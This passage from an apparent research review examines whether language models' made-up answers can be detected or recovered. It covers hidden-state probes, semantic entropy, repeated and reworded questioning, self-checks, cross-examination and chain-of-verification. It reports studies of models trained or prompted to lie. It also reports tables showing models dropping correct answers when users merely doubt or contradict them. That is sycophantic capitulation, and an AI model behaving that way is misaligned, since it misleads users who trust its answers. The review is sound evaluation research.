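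In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge in the models' hidden states, separately from their outputs. Without using any labelled answers, they searched for a truth direction, along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. This direction gave the right answer to 71.2% of two-way questions on average, against 67.2% for the models' outputs. On a yes-or-no question, detecting a false answer also identifies the true one, because ruling out "yes" leaves only "no". If the question asks for a town, though, ruling out Minneapolis still leaves thousands of possible answers.

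The boldest wording is the title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They made most of their true and false sentences from tables of facts (one false example is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34") and trained a probe to tell them apart, so the experiments did not involve lying in the ordinary sense. The probe classified 71–83% of these sentences correctly, depending on the model, but did worse on sentences that a model had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell suggested using the probe to mark false statements, or to delete them and have the model write new ones, though this would not ensure that the new ones were true.

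To show that a model is lying, a researcher would also need evidence that it represents the opposite of what it outputs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to meet this condition and used their written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

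### Does the training text contain the truth often enough?

One argument for the proposal is that training text repeats most well-known facts many times, so a model that gets one wrong has probably still learned it, and the correct answer may well be recoverable. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get facts as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday wrong, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination about facts that tend to appear more than once.

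Calderon and colleagues provide some of the best support for this. A model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Models in the study were worse at answering such reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the right answer in a multiple-choice version.

The argument doesn't help with a fact that the model never learned, unless the model can infer it from other facts. For example, the training data might say that Halvorsen was born in the same town as her brother and, somewhere else, that her brother was born in Duluth. A model could then work out that she was born in Duluth without ever having read it. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models failed to supply in their original context but got right after reasoning. Such cases were less common, and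 some may have been educated guesses or facts that the storage test missed.

### Do true claims fit together better than false ones?

If Halvorsen was born in Duluth, her obituary, her school records and her parents' address should all be consistent with that. Invented details have no such common source, so they may contradict each other. Training may therefore favour the truth, and an investigator may be able to find it by looking for the answer that best fits everything else.

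In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training has this effect. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one condition and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave that solution and every error his program could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

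| Model size (weights) | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-weight models modestly preferred the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent falsehood. (The scores slightly below 50% in the last column arise largely because the false solutions were shorter.) In a similar experiment with models of up to three billion weights, the correct solution scored 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent rule. The models slightly preferred the truth over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov can't explain why. When he consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", the models didn't prefer the true version. These models are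 far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

His method also shows how the true answer can be the most common one even if a model has no preference for truth. Suppose half of the texts on some question give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over twelve wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The right answer is far more likely than any other because the errors are split among so many alternatives. An investigator who asks repeatedly and takes the most common answer would usually get the right one, even if the model had no internal sense of truth.

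The advantage disappears when the errors agree, as in a popular misconception. When solutions that followed a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, Krestnikov's models preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons. At 80 to 20, they preferred it in 90%.

### Does a guess look different from a memory?

The remaining argument is that a model must be in a different internal state when it guesses than when it recalls a fact. Azaria and Mitchell go further and argue that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to be followed by a statement that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets. A model has to distinguish the two sentences to predict what comes next.

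They also explain that a model might output a falsehood anyway because it can't take back a token. Their example is "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so once the model had produced "the republic of", it could no longer finish the sentence correctly. This kind of error looks recoverable, since a different opening might lead to the right country.

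However, a detector that tells guessing from recall would flag a correct guess and miss a misconception the model had learned well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truthfulness. Azaria and Mitchell's argument has a similar weakness. To predict the next sentence, a model needs to represent whether *writers* treat a claim as false. If everyone who writes about Halvorsen wrongly believes that she was born in Minneapolis, no one corrects the claim, and representing it as false wouldn't help the model predict what they write.

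Christiano and colleagues anticipated that a system trained to report the information in the camera model might instead learn to report what a human would conclude from the footage. Kadavath and colleagues also say explicitly that their self-evaluation tests count an answer as correct if humans accept it. For most facts, what people accept is also what is true, so a test of ordinary facts can't show which of the two a model represents.

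Evidence that models have something like beliefs doesn't settle this either. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single number from a model's answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, this worked well enough that he considers it useful to describe them as having beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for beliefs by checking whether answers to related questions agree, and reports that larger models pass these checks more often. But a model that consistently placed Halvorsen's birth in Minneapolis would pass too. Such work makes it more plausible that there is a stable belief to find, but that belief may still be false.

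### What the medical comparison suggests

The medical meaning of "confabulation" gives no particular reason to expect more questions to help. Questions trigger provoked confabulation, and patients often remain confident when shown contrary evidence. Children pressed by an interviewer to describe an event that never happened may later remember their invention as real. Offering possible answers isn't safe either, because Korsakoff's patients who confabulate are more likely than healthy adults to "recognise" words that were not on the list they studied.

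This isn't evidence against the proposal, because questioning a chatbot doesn't normally change its weights, whereas questioning a patient can alter the memory being investigated. An investigator can therefore ask a model the same question in a thousand separate conversations, none of which contains the earlier answers.

### What would count as evidence?

To flag false claims, a detector should give them higher suspicion scores than true ones on topics it wasn't trained on, and it should do better than a crude rule that ignores the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about obscure people and gets 30 right. A rule that flags every answer about an obscure person has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half, although it can't distinguish true claims about obscure people from false ones. Kadavath and colleagues raise this problem,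 noting that a model trained to predict its own success might learn how hard questions are in general. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

If a detector did no better than chance among questions of similar difficulty, that would count against the claim that it can flag made-up answers. If it caught scattered guesses but missed repeated misconceptions, it would still be useful, but it would be detecting uncertainty rather than falsehood.

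When a probe is tested on selecting the true answer from a list, the list should contain wrong answers that the model is likely to give, including any popular misconception. Gekhman and colleagues credit a model with hidden knowledge only if an internal score ranks answers better than every score based on the model's output probabilities. The comparison should also account for training, because a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples while the model usually answers without any. *Cognitive Dissonance* gave an older model, GPT2-XL, further training on correct answers. The model's ordinary output then beat a probe of the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets of questions and lost by 1.7 on a third. A probe that beats only a model without such training may owe its advantage to the labelled examples.

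To elicit the truth, a procedure has to get the model to produce the right answer without a hint and then identify it as the final answer. If the right answer is Duluth and the model gives it once in ten attempts, the user still has to choose among the cities it named. Agreement with a leading question such as "Wasn't it Duluth?" proves little if the model would also have agreed to Cleveland. The natural baseline is to ask the original question as many times as the procedure queries the model and take the most common answer.

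A fair test of whether further questioning recovers the truth also counts the right answers that it changes to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a follow-up question corrects 10 of its 40 errors but changes 15 of its right answers to wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the errors would report that the follow-up recovered the truth in 25% of cases, even though the number of right answers fell from 60 to 55.

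## Does asking the same question many times expose made-up answers?

A model that is guessing where Edith Halvorsen was born will probably name several cities over ten attempts, while a model that has learned Einstein's birthplace will answer Ulm every time. An investigator can therefore look for guesses by counting disagreements, without access to the model's weights or a list of correct answers. Differences in wording complicate the count. A program that compared answers letter by letter would count "Ulm", "It was Ulm" and "Einstein was born in the city of Ulm" as three answers instead of one.

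### From ten answers to one number

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in three steps.

They first put the same question to a model ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary. Another language model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which means that neither could be true while the other was false. The sorting model also sees the question, because "Ulm" on its own entails nothing. Finally, they compute

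H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose the ten answers about Halvorsen are Minneapolis five times, St. Paul three times and Duluth twice. The three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so H is about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). H is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and about 2.30, its maximum, if they all differ in meaning. The investigator chooses a cut-off and flags every question that scores above it.

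This version needs only the text of the answers. A second version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, but Farquhar and colleagues found the two performed about equally well.

The sorting can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two groups and flagged a question that the model had answered correctly. The number of possible answers also affects the score. A pure guess between yes and no can score at most 0.69, which is less than the score in the Halvorsen example, even if the model is guessing in both cases.

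Semantic entropy also scores the question as a whole rather than each answer. Minneapolis and Duluth share the score of 1.03, so the measure can flag the question but can't identify the right city. An investigator who had to choose would naturally take the most common answer, which here is wrong.

### How well it flags errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models, now several generations old, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used five sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). They withheld the passages containing the answers. For each question, they graded one answer produced at a low temperature and tested whether the entropy of the ten other answers predicted that the graded answer was wrong.

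| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.687 |

A randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. This test counted all errors, including those the model makes consistently, which the method isn't designed to catch. Using the score to decline the most doubtful questions raised accuracy on the rest.

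A biography makes many claims, so two versions may differ only because one covers the subject's family and the other their career. Farquhar's team had a program extract 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the team averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

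In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had already used repeated answers to check longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, then labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73% of them. For each article they generated 20 more on the same subject. In the most successful version of the method, they asked ChatGPT whether each of these supported the sentence being tested. Averaged over all cut-offs for flagging a sentence, 93.4% of the sentences this version flagged contained errors.

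By comparison, flagging sentences at random would score 73%, and using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5%. Manakul and colleagues also tried the harder task of finding completely made-up sentences in articles that were at least partly relevant, where the method scored 53% against 30% for random flagging. Comparing each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with GPT-3's other attempts, barely improved the detection of errors (93.6%). But it improved the ranking of whole articles by accuracy, raising the correlation with human ratings from 0.78 to 0.86.

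The main practical drawback is the added computation, since every question needs five to ten extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, remove the need for extra answers once their probe is trained. The probe uses the hidden states behind a single answer to predict whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. It can do this fairly well even before the model produces the first token of its answer. Training the probe requires repeated answers but no answer key.

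On question sets not used in training, these probes detected errors better than probes trained on correctness, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They did not perform as well as the full ten-answer method. They also share its weaknesses, because a probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to rate an error as safe when the model repeats it consistently.

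### What later tests found

Results since 2024 have mostly been lower. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that many studies of detectors graded answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, a method that often disagrees with human judgement. The paper graded the answers again with a language model, which agreed more closely with people. Semantic entropy then averaged 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B across three sets of questions, and was the most stable of the methods tested. The score of another method, based on token probabilities, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on questions from Google searches.

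The same paper found that simple rules based on answer length often did as well as semantic entropy or better. This seriously weakens any claim that semantic entropy detects something specific to made-up answers, since an answer's length doesn't directly show whether it is true.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports scores between 0.66 and 0.78 for three small models before any further training. On the benchmark used in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features scored 0.825. The 2024 score of 0.79 is therefore best read as a good result for particular models and questions.

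Repeated answers can also supply a confidence score. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by meaning and treat the largest group's share of the total as the model's confidence in the answer that group gives. They tested this on commercial models from five families: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral.

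This share tends to be too high. If a model is equally likely to name either of two cities, the city named more often in ten attempts will have about 62% of the answers on average, although its true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore also choose the answer from one batch of attempts and measure its share in another. The resulting confidence usually matched the models' accuracy better than their stated confidence did. They add that this measure reflects agreement rather than correctness, so a model can score 100% and be wrong every time.

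### Errors that come out the same every time

If the weights strongly favour the wrong answer, Minneapolis, ten attempts give an entropy of zero, just as ten correct answers would. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes this failure for five identical wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address such errors, but a user who sees a score of zero can't tell whether the answer is true.

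Such errors aren't rare. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the identical output in all ten attempts for about 12% of the SQuAD questions it got wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on varying errors, using four models and two sets of questions. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer.

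| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the output | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training when the model's errors varied across repeated answers, and the worst when the model repeated the same error. Its AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some true answers also vary. Suppose every self-consistent error has zero entropy, as do 80% of the true answers. If each error is paired with each true answer, the true answer has higher entropy in 20% of the pairs and ties with the error in the rest. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.4.

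An overall score therefore depends on the mixture of errors in the test. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones will score 0.79 if a quarter of the errors are self-consistent, but about 0.68 if half are. The mixture also changes with the size of the model. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much less frequent as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A larger model makes fewer errors overall, but repeated questioning would catch a smaller share of them. Farquhar's team saw no such decline between models of 7 and 70 billion weights, but it used older models and different questions.

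One possible remedy is to check the output's probability as well as whether the answers agree. A model that gives Minneapolis a probability of 80% will still name it ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and the probability would then show uncertainty that the ten answers don't. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that this could catch consistent errors in principle. In the results in the table, however, output probability did little better than chance on most of the self-consistent errors.

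A second model may help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 14B. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model process the question and answer, and combined a probe of its hidden states with a probe of the original model. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. The method is useful for checking answers, but it no longer measures what the first model knows.

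Li and colleagues tried to make the errors less consistent. They trained models on correct answers phrased in many ways, and found that the models' wrong answers then varied more in meaning. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. However, ordinary training on the same kind of task raised it to 0.803, so only about a third of the gain came from the varied phrasing.

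### Rewording the question

Repeating a question in the same words shows only the variation due to sampling, and a different wording might produce an answer that the original doesn't. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty separately, and cites earlier evidence that paraphrases of one question can produce both right and wrong answers.

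Kim and colleagues based their definitions of error types, introduced earlier, on a re-elicitation test that uses such paraphrases. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Besides the original prompt, they used 30 hint-free paraphrases of each question, three instructions asking for a short answer, and five sampling settings. If they combined every paraphrase with every instruction and setting, each question had 450 conditions. A second version of the test added a fourth instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain.

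A wrong answer counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under at least one condition. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, the wrong answer counts as expressed uncertainty. Otherwise, it counts as a confabulation.

A paraphrase that gave away part of the answer would spoil the test. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer after the original question and after each paraphrase. The difference was close to zero on average, both for questions where some paraphrase corrected the model's answer and for questions where none did.

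The test doesn't need all 30 paraphrases. Labels based on about ten agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The labels were also fairly stable across sampling settings. Llama's answers were identical only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows.

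| Label | Without the invitation to admit uncertainty | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

This appears to support the recovery proposal. For more than six in ten wrong answers, at least one condition produced the right answer without a search or any change to the weights. For most of the remaining questions, at least one response expressed doubt when an instruction allowed it.

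In the median semantic illusion, however, only 17% of the variants gave the right answer for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The models could give the right answer, but it was seldom their most common one.

A single admission of doubt, under any condition, is enough to change a question's label from confabulation to "expressed uncertainty". The answer to the original question stays the same, so a user who asked it once could still receive a confident falsehood, despite the fall in confabulations.

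### Which methods worked on which errors

Kim and colleagues then used the labelled questions to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or the labels. Seven detectors relied on a measure of uncertainty. The next table gives average results for the uncertainty-based methods. Each correction rate is the share of flagged errors that a method corrected.

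| Label | Missed, no invitation | Missed, with invitation | Corrected, no invitation | Corrected, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

(The invitation here affects only how Kim and colleagues labelled the questions.)

The clearest difference is in correction, where the methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only about 4% of the confabulations. Detection hardly differed between the two under the first set of labels. Under the second set, which counts a wrong answer as a confabulation only if the model never admitted doubt even when invited to, the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. That figure is uncertain because these confabulations make up only 4% of the wrong answers and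 the miss rate varied between methods with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

It would be circular to define confabulations as errors that rewording can't correct and then report that rewording doesn't correct them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the difference also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers part of the objection, but the labels also sort questions by difficulty. A question that a model gets right under 15% of conditions is easier for it than one it never gets right, so almost any second attempt should succeed more often on the easier question.

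The detectors were best at flagging expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because they don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. A user might disagree, because the original answer to such a question was still wrong and may have sounded confident.

Results also depended on which uncertainty signal a method used. Methods based on the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that compared the meanings of several answers, such as SelfCheckGPT, corrected the most semantic illusions. Methods based on signals from inside the model detected confabulations more often than any other kind of method did. They also detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions. This fits the findings of Tan and colleagues, whose probes also did best on errors that repeated answers couldn't expose. The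 evidence is thin, though, because only four of the methods used internal signals and both models were small.

Only methods that brought in outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. Methods that intervene while the model is generating its answer corrected a few. One of these, NoVo, chooses from a list of candidate answers, so some of its successes may come from picking a correct answer from the list rather than drawing one out of the model.

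### Who knows which rewording was right?

As Kim and colleagues tried more paraphrases, the share of confabulations reclassified as semantic illusions rose from 18% to 24% before levelling off. A confabulation label therefore depends partly on the paraphrases tried, and doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

The larger problem for anyone hoping to recover the truth is that the test requires already knowing the right answer. Suppose that 30 rewordings of the question about Halvorsen produce Minneapolis 20 times, St. Paul six times and Duluth four times. Duluth, the right answer, makes up 13% of the total, as the right answer does in Llama's median semantic illusion. A researcher who knows that she was born in Duluth can label the error a semantic illusion and say that the model had access to the fact. A user who doesn't know her birthplace has good reason to distrust Minneapolis because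 the answers disagree (the semantic entropy is 0.86), but can't tell from the counts that Duluth is right, and a majority vote would return the original error.

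## Does cross-examining the model expose or correct its errors?

A user can ask the model whether its answer about Halvorsen's birthplace is right, or what else should be true if she was born in Minneapolis, instead of repeating the original question. This might work even if the model rarely produces "Duluth", since judging an answer can be easier than finding one.

### Asking the model to mark its own answer

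The simplest check is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested on models with up to 52 billion weights. The prompt shows the question and the model's proposed answer, followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The investigator reads the probability the model gives to "(A)". This probability is more informative than a yes or no, because a model would usually answer yes whether it put the probability of "True" at 51% or 99%.

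Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability the model gave that its answer was true was poorly calibrated and tended to be close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On short questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. If those samples include Minneapolis, St. Paul and Duluth, their disagreement is already evidence that the model was guessing, so this version partly relies on repeated sampling.

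Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. This makes sense because a model has already given its own false answers a fairly high probability.

P(True) still works reasonably well on some newer small models. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, compared with 0.56 for the model's stated confidence. However, Tan and colleagues found that P(True)-style questions did much worse on errors that models repeat consistently.

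Asking a model whether its answer is correct can leave almost all of its errors undetected. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles. When asked whether each of its answers was correct, it labeled every right answer correct but only 4.34% of the wrong ones incorrect. Riddles differ from factual questions, but the result shows that a model can be among the most accurate and still be nearly useless at detecting its own errors.

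### Asking about something else

Detectives often interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because it is harder for witnesses to match each other's invented details than to all answer yes. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied this idea to made-up books and articles. They had each of six models list 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. Four experts who checked 100 of GPT-4's titles agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

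They then compared two kinds of question. A direct question asked whether the work existed, and they scored it by the share of ten replies that said yes. An indirect question asked who had written the work. They asked it in three separate conversations, then had the model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4 the two kinds worked about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. Combining them worked best for every model, but neither kind was effective on the smaller Llama models.

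Indirect questions fail to expose an invented title when it suggests a likely author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also flags some real works as invented because the model can't recall who wrote them. The newest models rarely invent references, so these results matter mainly as evidence about the technique.

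*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated a fuller interrogation. One model, the examiner, receives a claim and writes questions about it for the model that made it. The examiner can write follow-up questions based on the replies, for up to five rounds, before it classifies the claim as correct or incorrect. The same model can fill both roles with different prompts.

In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and it describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. The questioning exposed the contradiction and also brought out the right answer, but the main test measured only whether errors were detected. Cohen and colleagues ran each cross-examination three times and took the majority verdict. The next table gives results for ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee on four sets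 of 1,000 factual questions.

| Questions | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Share of claims rejected in cross-examination that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

Cross-examination caught two to four times as many false claims as asking the model whether it was sure. But each examination took about seven questions on average, so three examinations took about 20 questions, and none of the rival methods asked the original question that many times. Some of the advantage may therefore come from asking more often. In about 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, the examiner at some point asked little more than a rephrased version of the original question.

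In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. For example, a model that claimed an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) repeated the figure under questioning and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such models have stored many false facts that are consistent with each other.

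### Checking a draft one fact at a time

Chain-of-verification tries to correct errors as well as detect them. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, plan questions to check it, answer them, and use the answers to write a final version. In their example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list omits her.

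Only about 17% of the entries Llama 65B gave in such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This is good evidence that a model can state a falsehood in a long answer and still produce the relevant fact when asked for it alone. The checks worked better when the prompt left out the model's draft, because the model tended to repeat its errors when the draft was included. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions.

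| Task | Measure | Draft | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Right entries per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| | Wrong entries per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | Facts per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| | Share of facts supported | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Questions with several short answers | Share of given answers that were right | 40% | 50% |
| | Share of right answers found | 38% | 46% |

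(The results are for the version of the method that did best on each task.)

The lists improved because the method removed wrong entries, but it also removed about a third of the right ones. In the biographies, supported facts fell slightly, from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones halved. Most of the improvement came from flagging claims and deleting them, but on the questions with several short answers, the model also found more of the right answers than before.

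The method helps less when the original question already asks for one fact, because the natural check repeats that question. To check "Edith Halvorsen was born in Minneapolis", for example, one would ask where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that what the model knows limits the improvement. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that, without outside data, the procedure may confirm a wrong answer.

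### What happens after "Are you sure?"

All these methods question the model without hinting at what the questioner wants to hear. An ordinary user who doubts an answer is more likely to say so, and models often respond by changing their answer.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 conversations in which ten models chose an answer from a fixed set of options and were then challenged. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

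However, every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. A change of answer is therefore a weak sign that the original answer was wrong. For GPT-4, using it as a detector would give an AUROC of about 0.60. But the new answers were less accurate overall, so a user who adopted them would, on average, be worse off.

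Later models vary widely in how they respond to being challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" The results for the three strongest models were as follows.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": repaired / lost | "You are wrong!": repaired / lost |
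|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers when the user merely expressed doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 71% of its own when told flatly that they were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly when asked if it was sure, correcting 7 of its 31 errors. These questions have to be worked out, so a second attempt may fix a slip, whereas it couldn't supply a missing fact.

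The rankings may not carry over to other tests. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested models over eight rounds of pressure and counted 92 failures for GPT-5.2, 115 for Gemini 2.5 and 441 for Claude 4.5.

### Does the pressure matter, or the answer that comes with it?

A user who says "No, it was Duluth" both disagrees and supplies an answer. To separate the two, Tran had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answer 200 trivia questions. It got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's next message.

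| What the user does | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Disagrees without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the 15 apparent losses after a correct correction are scoring errors.)

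When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected most of its errors, and it made little difference whether the user also disagreed. Disagreement alone corrected 12 answers and made 71 right answers wrong. The request to answer again included an instruction to keep the answer unless sure it was wrong, which may have discouraged changes, but a plain "Again, briefly" corrected only four answers. Across 27 everyday rewordings of the messages that Tran also tried, an average of 2.6% of all answers went from wrong to right when the user named no answer, compared with 27.5% when the user named the right one. Other models showed the same pattern. On every full set of questions that Tran retained, stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

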